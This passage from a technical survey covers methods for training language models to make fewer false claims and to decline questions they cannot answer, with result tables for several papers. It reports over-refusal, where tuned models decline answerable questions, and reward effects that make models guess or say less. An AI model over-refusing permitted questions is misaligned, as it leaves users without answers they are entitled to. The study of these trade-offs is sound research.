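where $x$ is the request, $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before DPO, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. At first both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of B and halving that of A lowers the loss to 0.63. Nothing in the formula identifies the flute as the mistake, so the method relies on many pairs. Ten biographies for each of 296 people gave up to 13,320.

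The other version of FactTune uses no outside reference. It turns each claim into a question, samples 20 answers from a pretrained model, and scores the claim by the share of answers in the largest group of matching answers. Suppose all 20 answers to the first question name the cello, 18 of 20 answers to the second name Paris, and only 8 of 20 answers to the third agree on a birth year. The three claims then score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4. As the paper describes the procedure, the score doesn't depend on whether the claim matches the most common answer. The claims in responses A and B produce the same three questions, so both responses average 0.77, apart from sampling noise, and naming the flute doesn't lower the score.

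A response that left out the birth year would average 0.95 and score higher than both. In the Wikipedia version, removing the wrong year from B would also give the same perfect score as correcting it. Either version can therefore teach a model to avoid subjects it is unsure about instead of getting them right.

The results show some of each. The table gives the average number of claims per response for Llama 2 7B.

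| Training | Biographies: true | Biographies: false | Medical answers: true | Medical answers: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| FactTune with Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| FactTune with model confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat, then FactTune with Wikipedia | 19.9 | 4.1 | 9.4 | 5.3 |

The model made more true claims and fewer false ones when tuned with Wikipedia scores. With confidence scores, it made slightly fewer true claims and many fewer false ones. The gains were smaller for Llama 2 Chat, which had already been through RL on human preferences, and its medical answers hardly changed.

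Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the training pairs and to grade the results, but they also paid people to check responses from the earlier Llama 1 model. By the human checkers' count, accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical answers, so the gain is not just an artefact of the automatic checker. The test was close to the training data, though, because it used the same two kinds of request. The people and medical conditions were new, but all were well known or common.

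### Why better-informed answers can make a model worse

FactTune's pairs come from a model's own responses. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran a pilot study with Llama 2 7B to test whether training on responses produced with more information gives better results. Giving the pretrained model retrieved documents raised the accuracy of its biographies from 39% to 55%. They then used these biographies to train the same model to write without documents.

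| Training | Accuracy | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by accuracy | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring biographies written with documents to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The model trained on the more accurate text was less accurate than the other, and much less accurate under DPO. The documents probably supplied facts that the model had never learned. DPO then rewarded it for the kind of detail that only someone with the documents could get right, and it kept producing such detail without them. Human-written answers carry the same risk, so this is the behaviour-cloning problem in long answers.

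Ordinary preference tuning also increased false claims by favouring long, detailed responses. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it made responses to general requests about 64% longer. False claims per biography rose from 26.8 to 35.0, while true ones rose only from 21.1 to 24.6.

Lin and colleagues designed FLAME to address both problems. They started with 3,200 requests and human answers from Open Assistant, a public collection, and prompted a tuned model to identify the requests that need facts. For requests that don't, such as one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, they kept the human answer. For requests that do, such as "Please give me a brief history of coffee", they had the pretrained model write ten answers after seeing five similar requests with human answers. The examples show the model the format, but the facts about coffee must come from its own weights.

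At the DPO stage, Lin and colleagues used pairs of responses ranked by helpfulness for all requests, and added pairs ranked by accuracy for the factual ones. They discarded an accuracy pair if its two responses differed too much in helpfulness.

| Training of Llama 2 70B | Accuracy on biographies | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with five example biographies in the prompt | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
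| Standard SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Standard SFT and DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| FLAME, SFT only | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| FLAME, SFT and DPO | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Biographies written by FLAME contained about one more true claim and six or seven fewer false ones than those written after the full standard training. FLAME was no less helpful, since a GPT-4 judge preferred its responses 51.2% of the time on 805 general requests. When Lin and colleagues applied DPO to the standard SFT model with accuracy pairs alone, the win rate was only 40.8%, which suggests that the helpfulness pairs were necessary.

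However, the tuned model still made more than twice as many false claims as the pretrained one did with five examples in the prompt, so FLAME undid only part of the harm from standard tuning. The test was harder than FactTune's because the training requests were general, not mainly biographies. On two broader sets of factual requests, FLAME raised accuracy from 42% to 49% and from 53% to 59%, although some requests in the second set came from Open Assistant.

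### Teaching the facts before the task

FLAME keeps unfamiliar facts out of the training answers. Prereq-Tune, which Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, instead teaches the model those facts beforehand. It uses LoRA, a technique that freezes a model and trains a small set of additional weights, which developers can later remove. Prereq-Tune trains two such sets in turn:

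$$\Delta_{\mathrm{know}} = \arg\min_{\Delta}\, \mathcal{L}(\theta_0 + \Delta;\, D_{\mathrm{know}}), \qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{skill}} = \arg\min_{\Delta}\, \mathcal{L}(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\mathrm{know}} + \Delta;\, D_{\mathrm{task}}).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the pretrained model, $D_{\mathrm{know}}$ contains plain statements of the facts, and $D_{\mathrm{task}}$ contains the requests and answers. For example, $\Delta_{\mathrm{know}}$ encodes the fact that John Estes was born in 1987. When the second stage includes a question about his birth year, the fact is already in the weights, so $\Delta_{\mathrm{skill}}$ can learn to retrieve it instead of learning to guess. Developers then remove $\Delta_{\mathrm{know}}$ and use $\theta_0 + \Delta_{\mathrm{skill}}$.

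For biographies, Liu and colleagues trained only on invented people, with five versions of each. One version of "Avery Linwood" might include only a birth year and another only a birthplace, and the target biography changes to match. The loss falls on every version only if the skill component writes what the current knowledge component contains. This would not work with real people, because the pretrained model might already have learned the facts missing from a version.

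In a separate test, Liu and colleagues attached new knowledge components with conflicting facts about the same invented people. The model's answers matched the attached component about 95% of the time, which is good evidence that the skill component learned to draw on stored facts.

With Llama 3 8B, accuracy on biographies of real people was 32.7% after SFT and 45.3% after Prereq-Tune, while the average number of claims fell from 20.8 to 16.0. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 7 true claims with either method, but 14 false claims with SFT and 9 with Prereq-Tune. So the model mostly learned which claims to leave out. Shorter answers alone don't explain the gain in accuracy, because Prereq-Tune still did better when Liu and colleagues varied the training answers to make the tuned models write more or less. When they trained on the same invented people but skipped the first stage, accuracy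 was only 15.4%.

A model that must give one short answer can't improve by leaving out the doubtful parts. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, Prereq-Tune raised accuracy only from 46.4% to 47.9%. The much larger gain on biographies is therefore weak evidence of how many facts the model can recall.

Liu and colleagues also reran parts of the earlier methods on their own data. FactTune reached 31.9% on biographies and FLAME 30.3%, both slightly below plain SFT. Their version of FLAME included only the training on self-written answers, without the sorting of requests or the preference tuning. They also excluded vague claims, such as that someone "continues to influence and inspire new generations", which can inflate a model's accuracy. The base model and training settings differed too, so it is unclear why the earlier gains disappeared. Kang and colleagues' RL method got 33.2%. Liu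 and colleagues say this is lower than originally reported because the original model made only 2.7 claims per biography.

### Cutting unfamiliar claims from the training answers

A simpler approach is to edit the unfamiliar claims out of existing answers. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, estimate how unfamiliar a claim $C$ is by looking at what else the model might have written at each token:

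$$u(C) = 1 - \prod_{t \in C} \frac{s_t}{s_t + d_t},$$

where $s_t$ is the total probability of likely alternatives that keep the meaning and $d_t$ that of alternatives that contradict it. Suppose a training answer says that Paris has two million inhabitants. If the model gives "two" a probability of 0.3 and other numbers 0.5, that token contributes a factor of $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$, and the claim gets a high uncertainty score. Wu and colleagues removed the most uncertain quarter of all claims and had a language model rewrite what was left.

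They tuned Llama 3.1 8B for three epochs on human-written answers to questions in seven fields, and tested it on biographies and on descriptions of things without a Wikipedia page. Cutting raised accuracy from 50% to 71% on biographies and from 74% to 89% on the other descriptions. But GPT-4o, told to ignore whether the answers were true, judged them less informative. Their score against a fixed comparison model fell from 15.6% to 10.0% on biographies and from 18.8% to 10.5% on the other descriptions. For Qwen 2.5 14B, accuracy rose by only 5 points on biographies and 2 points on the other descriptions.

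Wu and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar facts do harm even in short training runs, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found almost no harm with early stopping. But removing claims also shortens the training answers, which could raise accuracy by itself.

Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, separated these two effects by also cutting claims at random. They compared Wikipedia text with text the model wrote itself. They filtered the self-written claims either by checking them against Wikipedia or by using a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true. They kept the number of claims per training answer equal across these methods, and used a refusal as the target if no claim survived.

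The paper calls the probe's outputs the model's "internal beliefs". More precisely, they are predictions of whether a claim is true, based on the model's activations, because the probe was trained on labels that an external checker produced for a separate set of subjects. The results below are for biographies written by Mistral 7B Instruct. The number of true claims is calculated from the averages, and claim counts exclude refusals.

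| Training answers | Accuracy | Claims per response | True claims | Requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | 30% | 63.1 | 18.7 | 1% |
| Wikipedia text | 55% | 10.1 | 5.5 | 27% |
| Self-written, cut at random | 53% | 12.5 | 6.7 | 29% |
| Self-written, checked against Wikipedia | 70% | 11.2 | 7.8 | 28% |
| Self-written, filtered by the probe | 77% | 10.5 | 8.0 | 29% |

About half of the 47-point gain came with random cutting, and the other half came from choosing claims well. The tuned model's responses were much shorter and contained fewer than half as many true claims as before. Accuracy therefore rose largely because the model said less, although it also chose claims better for a fixed length. Wu and colleagues' gains may have a similar explanation.

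The probe beat the Wikipedia check even though the claims it selected were less accurate. Newman and colleagues looked at claims on which the two filters disagreed and found that those accepted only by the probe tended to be less detailed. Training on them may teach the model to make vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

Wu and colleagues also tried to keep the lost detail by leaving each answer whole and adding a list of its uncertain claims. Their measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of false claims that the model flags and the share of true claims that it leaves alone. Flagging at random scores 50%. In their main tests, the tuned models scored between 50% and 55%, so the warnings were almost useless for finding errors. The models were better at flagging claims with high uncertainty scores (57% to 72%). But a model can be confident about false claims and uncertain about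 true ones, so even the best possible cutoff on those scores would have reached only 57% to 66% for false claims.

### Changing the loss on the words that carry facts

PRISM also leaves the training answers whole, but makes the model less confident of their doubtful claims. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, extract the facts from each answer, mark the tokens that express them, and give each sentence a risk score between 0 and 1. A sentence takes on the risk of any earlier sentence it depends on. The loss is

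$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_t \alpha_t\,\big[-\log(1 - p_t)\big],$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the target token, $N$ is the number of fact-bearing tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The usual SFT loss pushes $p_t$ up, and the added term pushes it down. The weight $\alpha_t$ equals the risk $r_t$ if the target token is the model's first choice and would remain so after multiplying its probability by $1 - r_t$ and sharing the rest among the other tokens. Otherwise it is zero.

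For example, suppose the target token has a probability of 0.6 and its nearest rival 0.2. At a risk of 0.4, the target would drop to 0.36 and the rival would rise to 0.32, so the correction applies. At a risk of 0.5, the target would drop to 0.30 and the rival would overtake it at 0.35, so no correction is made. This rule is meant to avoid training the model towards another answer that may also be wrong. But under this formula, a claim with the maximum risk score never gets a correction, and the model learns to imitate it.

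The researchers report that PRISM gets better average factual scores than SFT on several base models, and find that its correction works best in small amounts. Two of the tests, PopQA and TriviaQA, came with five retrieved passages per question, and the third scored whether responses agreed with a supplied reference. The scores therefore don't measure memory, and we don't yet know how much PRISM would help a model that has to answer from it.

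### New subjects and unfamiliar people

Newman and colleagues tuned each model on biographies, plot summaries or medical definitions, then tested it on all three to see whether the training transferred. The table gives Mistral's accuracy with the probe filter, followed by the share of requests it declined.

| Tuned on | Biographies | Plots | Medical definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 30% (1%) | 14% (0%) | 35% (0%) |
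| Biographies | 77% (29%) | 60% (3%) | 54% (0%) |
| Plots | 69% (45%) | 71% (32%) | 52% (1%) |
| Medical definitions | 57% (3%) | 54% (1%) | 69% (18%) |

Tuning on one subject usually improved accuracy on the others, though by less than tuning on the subject itself. For Llama 2 Chat, it did so in five of six cases. In the sixth, tuning on medical definitions lowered accuracy on plots from 47% to 46%.

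Refusals transferred much less evenly. After tuning on biographies, Mistral declined 29% of biography requests but no medical ones. Its medical answers still became more accurate and shorter, with about 24 claims each instead of 66.

Liu and colleagues found similar transfer between biographies and medical summaries. A model tuned with Prereq-Tune on one task was about as accurate on the other as a model tuned directly on that second task. But all these tasks involve writing a factual summary of a named subject, so the trials provide little evidence about very different kinds of request.

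Accuracy remained low for less familiar people. On this part of Liu and colleagues' test, it was 16.8% with SFT and 23.0% with Prereq-Tune. The Prereq-Tune model still made about 14 claims per biography, and more than 10 of them were false. It would have done better to decline most of these requests. Liu and colleagues also trained a version to answer "I don't know" to short questions. It declined 85.6% of the questions it couldn't answer, barely more than the 85.3% for ordinary refusal tuning, but it also declined 34% of the questions it could answer.

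## Transfer tests: whether learned refusal carries over to new questions

Users rarely ask the questions a developer trained on, so refusal tuning is useful only if it carries over to new ones. When it doesn't, the model may go back to guessing, or it may decline questions it could have answered. A good transfer test therefore needs both questions the model can answer and questions it can't, but several published tests have only one kind. What has changed since training also matters, whether it is the source of the questions, their subject, the wording of the prompt or the whole task.

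### Training a model to express doubt

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) made an early, strong claim that learned refusal transfers to new questions. They first ask the pretrained model every question in the tuning set. Questions where the model's answer matches the reference go into a "certain" set, and the rest go into an "uncertain" set. They then write training examples containing the question, the correct answer, a follow-up question asking whether the model is sure, and the reply "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on the set.

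Suppose a model names the capital of France correctly but gets the winner of the 2010 Rosenblatt award wrong. Training then teaches it to answer "Paris" and add that it is sure, and to answer "Michio Sugeno" and add that it is unsure. The training therefore still includes facts the model lacked, which can itself do harm. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the answer with an expression of doubt, and later studies often use that version.

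A variant finds the doubtful questions without any reference answers. It samples ten answers to each question and measures how much they vary:

$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the samples that give answer $j$. Ten identical answers give $u = 0$, and ten different ones give about 2.3. The half of the questions with the highest $u$ get the reply "I am unsure". This version usually scored higher than the original.

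To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues split ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and MMLU by subject, then trained on half the subjects and tested on the rest. They also trained on five datasets together and tested on a sixth, HaluEval. They measured average precision, which is calculated by ranking all the answers from most to least confident. At each right answer, they took the share of answers so far that were right, then averaged these shares. A model with two right answers and one wrong one scores 100% if the wrong answer ranks last and 58% if it ranks first.

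| Model size | ParaRel, new subjects: R-Tuning | Ordinary tuning | MMLU, new subjects: R-Tuning | Ordinary tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 69.4% | 68.4% | 24.8% | 26.1% |
| 7 billion | 74.6% | 78.1% | 68.7% | 66.4% |
| 13 billion | 77.3% | 64.1% | 77.4% | 67.4% |

R-Tuning did better than ordinary tuning in four of the six comparisons. The largest model gained 10 to 13 points, but the smaller ones showed no consistent gain. R-Tuning also scored higher on HaluEval, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusal is a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the task.

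Average precision does not fully support that conclusion, because it depends only on which answers are right and how the model ranks them by confidence. A model that is unsure about every answer can still score 100% if it is slightly more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. These results are evidence that a confidence ranking can carry over, at least in the largest model. To decline the right questions, a model also needs a confidence cutoff that suits the new dataset.

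### Similar questions with opposite labels

Replacing the answers to failed questions with "I don't know" gives the model a definite cutoff for refusing, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy fell from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, a loss of more than a third of the model's right answers on each.

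Zhu and colleagues trace this partly to what they call static conflict. Suppose a model correctly names the capital of one small district in six attempts out of ten, and the capital of the next district in four. With a threshold of one half, the first question keeps its answer and the second gets "I don't know". The model may represent the two questions almost identically, so training pushes the same representation towards an answer and a refusal at once. To measure how common this is, they found the answered question most similar to each refused one. For many refused questions, the cosine similarity was above 0.97 out of a possible 1.

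This also explains why one can't simply increase transfer and reduce over-refusal together. A model declines a new question because its internal representation of that question resembles those of questions it learned to decline. If its representations of questions it can answer are also similar, it will decline those too. Kaplan and colleagues give a similar explanation of forgetting, in which training on one place name affects the answer for another.

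The other cause, dynamic conflict, comes from labels that go out of date. Developers label questions by what the model knows before tuning starts, but tuning can bring out knowledge that the model couldn't use before. Zhu and colleagues briefly tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and confidently. The probability it gave the correct option rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where that probability had been below one half. Some of those rises may have been too small to make a question answerable, but some questions labelled "I don't know" probably had become answerable, and the model was still learning to refuse them.

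Their method, CRaFT, removes both kinds of conflict from the training data. For open questions, it samples $N = 10$ answers and calculates the model's certainty as their average similarity,

$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{j \neq k} \cos\big(E(\hat a_j), E(\hat a_k)\big),$$

where $E(\hat a_j)$ is a vector that represents the meaning of answer $j$. CRaFT keeps the correct answers for questions that the model gets right with high certainty, and uses "I don't know" for those it gets wrong with low certainty. It drops a refusal example if the short round of tuning improved the model's answer.

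Zhu and colleagues report better overall performance than with the standard method. However, CRaFT tends to leave out questions that the model always gets wrong in the same way, because the model is highly certain of those answers. The model therefore gets little direct training in declining questions that it answers confidently but wrongly.

### Training on activations

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) developed CASAL, which trains a model to refuse without showing it any refusals. They sample ten answers to each question, and count the question as known if at least seven are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong. At one layer of the network, they record the activations, the numbers that represent the question at that point. They average these separately over known and unknown questions, which gives $\bar a_{\mathrm{k}}$ and $\bar a_{\mathrm{u}}$. For an unknown question $x$ with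 activations $a(x)$, the target is

$$t(x) = a(x) + \alpha\,(\bar a_{\mathrm{u}} - \bar a_{\mathrm{k}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. Known questions get a shift in the opposite direction. Earlier researchers had found that adding such shifts while a model runs makes it admit uncertainty more often. CASAL makes the change permanent by training part of that one layer to minimise $\lVert t(x) - a(x)\rVert^2$.

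Yang and colleagues trained models on TriviaQA and tested them on EntityQA, a different set of questions about named entities. They compared CASAL with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a form of RL that scores several responses to the same question against one another.

| Training on TriviaQA | Unknown EntityQA questions attempted | Known questions declined | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 12.9% | 95.8% |
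| SFT | 23.1% | 29.8% | 80.8% |
| DPO | 18.3% | 22.0% | 87.4% |
| GRPO | 12.8% | 17.3% | 85.2% |
| CASAL | 11.7% | 13.8% | 95.8% |

All four methods carried over to the new dataset. CASAL stands out because it hardly increased refusals of known questions, whereas SFT more than doubled them. The accuracy figures must leave out refusals, since CASAL's 95.8% accuracy and 13.8% refusal rate add up to more than 100%. A method can therefore have high accuracy and still refuse too often, so the refusal column is needed to detect over-refusal.

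Yang and colleagues may have copied the wrong baseline for the untrained model. Its scores in this table, 50.7% and 95.8%, also appear elsewhere in the paper as its results on part of TriviaQA, and another table gives its accuracy on known EntityQA questions as 88.6%. The actual drop could therefore be larger or smaller than the reported drop from 50.7% to 11.7%. A wrong baseline wouldn't affect the comparison between the four trained models.

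In another CASAL test, learned refusal carried over less well to a different part of the same dataset than it had to a new dataset. TriviaQA has one part built from Wikipedia and another from web pages. Training with CASAL on the Wikipedia part cut the share of unknown questions the model attempted from 48.2% to 20.5% on that part, but only from 50.7% to 32.4% on the web part.

Both tests are also easier than ordinary use, because they leave out questions that the model gets right about half the time. CRaFT's conflicting labels arise on these questions, and a good cutoff matters most for them. CASAL also relies on known and unknown questions producing different activations, which may not happen for every kind of error.

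### Rewards for declining

RL can teach a model almost never to decline. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition mathematics with one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A wrong guess scored the same as declining, so the break-even rule favours answering every time. After training, the models refused at most 16% of the unanswerable questions in each of three tests, and usually about 1%.

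The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave the model a point for declining to answer them. They made most of the replacements by removing a condition or making it vague. For example, one problem asks which number was erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers, given the average of the rest. The altered version omits that the list starts at 1, so it has many solutions. The model trained only on ordinary problems made an assumption and answered 37, while the one trained on the mixture identified the missing condition and responded "I don't know".

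Refusal learned on mathematics carried over to general questions. On SelfAware, which includes questions such as where all aliens are located, the three larger models refused 70% to 99% of the unanswerable questions. The smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, refused only 35%. Accuracy on answerable mathematics questions mostly fell by 5 points or less.

However, Shi and colleagues tested no answerable questions outside mathematics, so a model that declined every factual question would get a perfect score on their SelfAware test. SelfAware's questions also have no known answer, and recognizing such questions is different from recognizing that one hasn't learned a known fact, such as the winner of an obscure award.

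Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, rewarded models for declining factual questions. A right answer earns 1 point, declining 0 and a wrong answer −1, so a model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%. They use GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question and calculates for each one the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

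where $r_i$ is that response's reward. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely. Suppose a group contains one refusal and one wrong answer. Their rewards are 0 and −1, so the refusal has an advantage of 1 and the wrong answer −1. If the group contains a refusal and a right answer, the refusal has an advantage of −1. The same reward therefore encourages refusal on some questions and discourages it on others. With a binary reward, which gives −1 for both refusals and wrong answers, a group with one of each would have no advantages and teach the model nothing.

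The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four sets of factual questions, without retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| R-Tuning, with "I don't know" as the answer | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RL with the binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The model declined about equally often after R-Tuning and TruthRL, but it kept almost all of its right answers with TruthRL and lost over a third of them with R-Tuning. So the two methods differ mainly in which questions the model declined.

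TruthRL's cutoff for answering still worked better on some kinds of question than others, even with the same reward and weights. On CRAG, one of the four sets, 70% of the answers the model attempted were right. On MuSiQue, whose questions require chaining several facts together, only 34% were. A model that answered only when its chance of being right was above 50% should be right more than half the time on any large set of questions, so this one clearly overestimated its chances on MuSiQue.

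### One set of rewards for short and long answers

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small reasoning models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, on several tasks at once. For short questions, a right answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, while a response in the wrong format earned −0.2. A model would therefore score best on average by answering whenever its chance of being right was above 10%. The training questions came from TriviaQA and mathematics, and a quarter of the mathematics problems were unanswerable.

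| Model | Test | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | TriviaQA | 36.5% → 45.9% | 61.5% → 27.9% |
| | SimpleQA | 1.9% → 2.2% | 51.1% → 14.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | TriviaQA | 33.7% → 45.4% | 65.9% → 28.9% |
| | SimpleQA | 2.7% → 1.8% | 70.6% → 13.0% |

Wrong answers fell even more steeply on SimpleQA, which was not in the training data, than on TriviaQA. The models know almost none of the answers to SimpleQA, so it mostly tests whether they decline to answer. When they did answer, they were still wrong nearly nine times out of ten. But with a 10% threshold, an answer with a 12% chance of being right is worth giving, so the reward may explain many of the remaining errors. MiMo-7B learned to decline faster than it learned to answer. During its training on TriviaQA, wrong answers fell sharply in the first 40 steps, and right answers became much more common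 only later.

Long answers had a stricter reward. A language model acting as judge broke each response into claims and gave 1 point if every claim had support and none otherwise, with deductions of up to 0.2 each for bad formatting and thin content. Some training questions came with a reference document. For others, only the judge saw the documents. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Test | Responses with no false or unsupported claim | Share of claims correct | Claims per response |
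|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding, with a document | 47.1% → 79.4% | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 |
| FActScore biographies | 5.0% → 44.2% | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 |
| LongFact, general topics | 38.0% → 73.0% | 89.9% → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 |

When the model was given a document, unsupported claims fell from about 1.4 to 0.3 per response, but supported claims also fell, from 7.1 to 3.9. Biographies improved more, with true claims rising from about 5 to 6 per biography and false ones falling from about 12 to 2. MiMo-7B improved much less on biographies. In its best result with this version of the training, over a quarter of its claims were true.

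Qwen3-4B now declined about 30% of the biography requests, which Wang and colleagues attribute to caution learned on short questions. The evidence for that is weak. Their tests count a response with no claims as fully accurate, so refusals may make up about two thirds of the 44.2% accuracy. If the training reward treated empty responses the same way, a refusal would have earned about 0.8 points, and the model could have learned to decline long requests directly. Rewarding the models for making more claims lengthened the responses but gave the lowest accuracy of the alternatives they tried.

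### When the instruction to decline is missing

In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, refusal did not transfer at all. They trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they tested the model without this instruction, it refused none of the unanswerable questions.

They conclude that the ability to refuse depends on the instruction and doesn't become a general skill. But they don't say how they rewarded refusals in the half of the training data without the instruction. If those refusals earned no reward, the model learned what it was trained to do, which was to decline only when the prompt mentions declining, so it would be odd to call the result a failure to generalise.

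Even if refusals earned points there, the model may never have received any, because reasoning models trained in the usual way almost never decline to answer unanswerable maths questions. When every response in a GRPO group is a wrong answer, all the rewards are 0, so all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Strict scoring could also have contributed, because without the instruction a model might point out that a condition is missing instead of saying "I don't know", and that could be marked as wrong. Counting refusals during training, separately for prompts with and without the instruction, would show which explanation is most likely.

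Researchers at Meta found a milder version of the same dependence in *ConfQA* (2025). They gave Llama 3.1 70B simple questions generated from DBpedia, a database of facts about people, places and things. They then trained the model to give the correct answer to the questions it had got right and to reply "I am unsure about the answer" to the rest. The training prompts also contained the sentence "Answer only if you are confident". Training took about 3,000 examples and one pass through the data.

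The researchers tested the model before and after training, with and without that sentence. Each cell gives the share of right answers, then the share of wrong ones.

| Test | Before, without the sentence | Before, with it | After, without it | After, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 52%, 26% | 47%, 26% | 50%, 18% | 32%, 5% |
| IMDb, films | 45%, 21% | 41%, 23% | 43%, 16% | 33%, 4% |
| SimpleQA | 20%, 36% | 17%, 35% | 17%, 27% | 5%, 2% |
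| CRAG | 59%, 26% | 58%, 20% | 57%, 23% | 39%, 4% |

Before training, the sentence did little to reduce wrong answers. Training alone cut them by 2 to 9 percentage points. Training and the sentence together cut them to 5% or less on every test, including the three that the researchers didn't train on. The model had learned how to act on the sentence, and this carried over to new sources and subjects.

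On SimpleQA, the share of right answers fell from 16.8% to 4.9%, and the model declined 93% of the questions. The refusals weren't simply random, though, because 70% of the answers it attempted were right, up from 32%. Over-refusal also does less harm if a refusal triggers a search. In a system that searched only when the model was unsure or the answer might have changed recently, 77.2% of SimpleQA answers were right, compared with 78.1% when it always searched.

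Some of the effect remained without the sentence, although all the training prompts had included it. The result may differ from Wang and colleagues' partly because of the starting model. Llama 3.1 70B declined 16% to 44% of the questions before this training, so the training only had to make an existing response more common.

Wang and colleagues recommend putting a refusal instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that developers place before a user's request. This seems sensible, and it lets a developer choose between caution and coverage without retraining the model. However, a test run with the instruction is weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a product that omits it.

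### Accuracy and new facts outside the training domain

Training models to give accurate long answers, rather than to refuse, has had mixed results on new material. *Mask-DPO* (2025) describes a form of DPO that masks parts of each response during training. The method raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's factual score from 30.3% to 39.4% on biographies, which were not in the training data. FactTune, which ranks a model's own answers by accuracy, reached 38.0%. Mask-DPO led by only 1.4 points on biographies, whereas on questions similar to the training data it had led by 21 points according to one automatic checker and by 3 according to another. Most of the benefit from masking may therefore have been specific to the training domain or the checker.

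ConfQA also carried over only partly to long answers. In tests where the prompt omitted the confidence sentence and asked for as much detail as possible, the precision of its biographies rose from 35% to 42%, and it declined to write 13% of them. On general factual requests, precision changed by less than 3 points.

*Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) reports that models tuned on factual preferences perform poorly outside the training domain, and suggests two possible causes. In under-alignment, the model has learned so little from the preference pairs that it answers new requests much as it did before. In over-alignment, it has learned a feature that happened to go with accuracy in the training pairs and applies it where it doesn't belong. For example, a model might learn that shorter biographies are better and then leave essential steps out of a recipe. The two causes call for different remedies,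 since more training on facts might help with under-alignment but make over-alignment worse.

Transfer is harder when the tuning data also has to supply the facts. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama 2 7B on question-and-answer pairs about Lamini, a software library that the model had probably never seen. The dataset has 1,260 pairs. The tuned model answered about 80% of the test questions correctly, but these were very similar to the training questions. Almost half of the correct answers also contained extra details, and the grading only compared the answers with a reference answer.

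The researchers then checked whether the model had learned what 39 of the library's functions do. Twenty-three had names that reveal their purpose, such as "add_data", and 16 had less helpful names, such as "improve". For each function, the model had to pass one test before moving on to the next.

| Test | Descriptive names | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the function | 20 of 23 | 3 of 16 |
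| Name the function that does a given task | 9 of 20 | 0 of 3 |
| Pick it from a list of similar names | 1 of 9 | – |
| Explain its similarity to a function in another product | 0 of 1 | – |

The paper's 0% for functions with uncommon names is weak evidence because it comes from only the three functions that reached the second test. The 3 out of 16 in the first test and the failure on eight of nine functions once similar names were available are better evidence. The model had apparently been working out what functions do from their names, which did not show on questions close to the training data.

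Porwal and colleagues did not train the model to decline questions, so this was not a test of refusal. But it suggests a risk for refusal tuning in a specialised field. If developers judge what a model knows by asking questions like those it trained on, they may label a function as known when the model can only guess from the function's name.

### Why the results differ

The tests with the best results changed one thing and kept much else the same.

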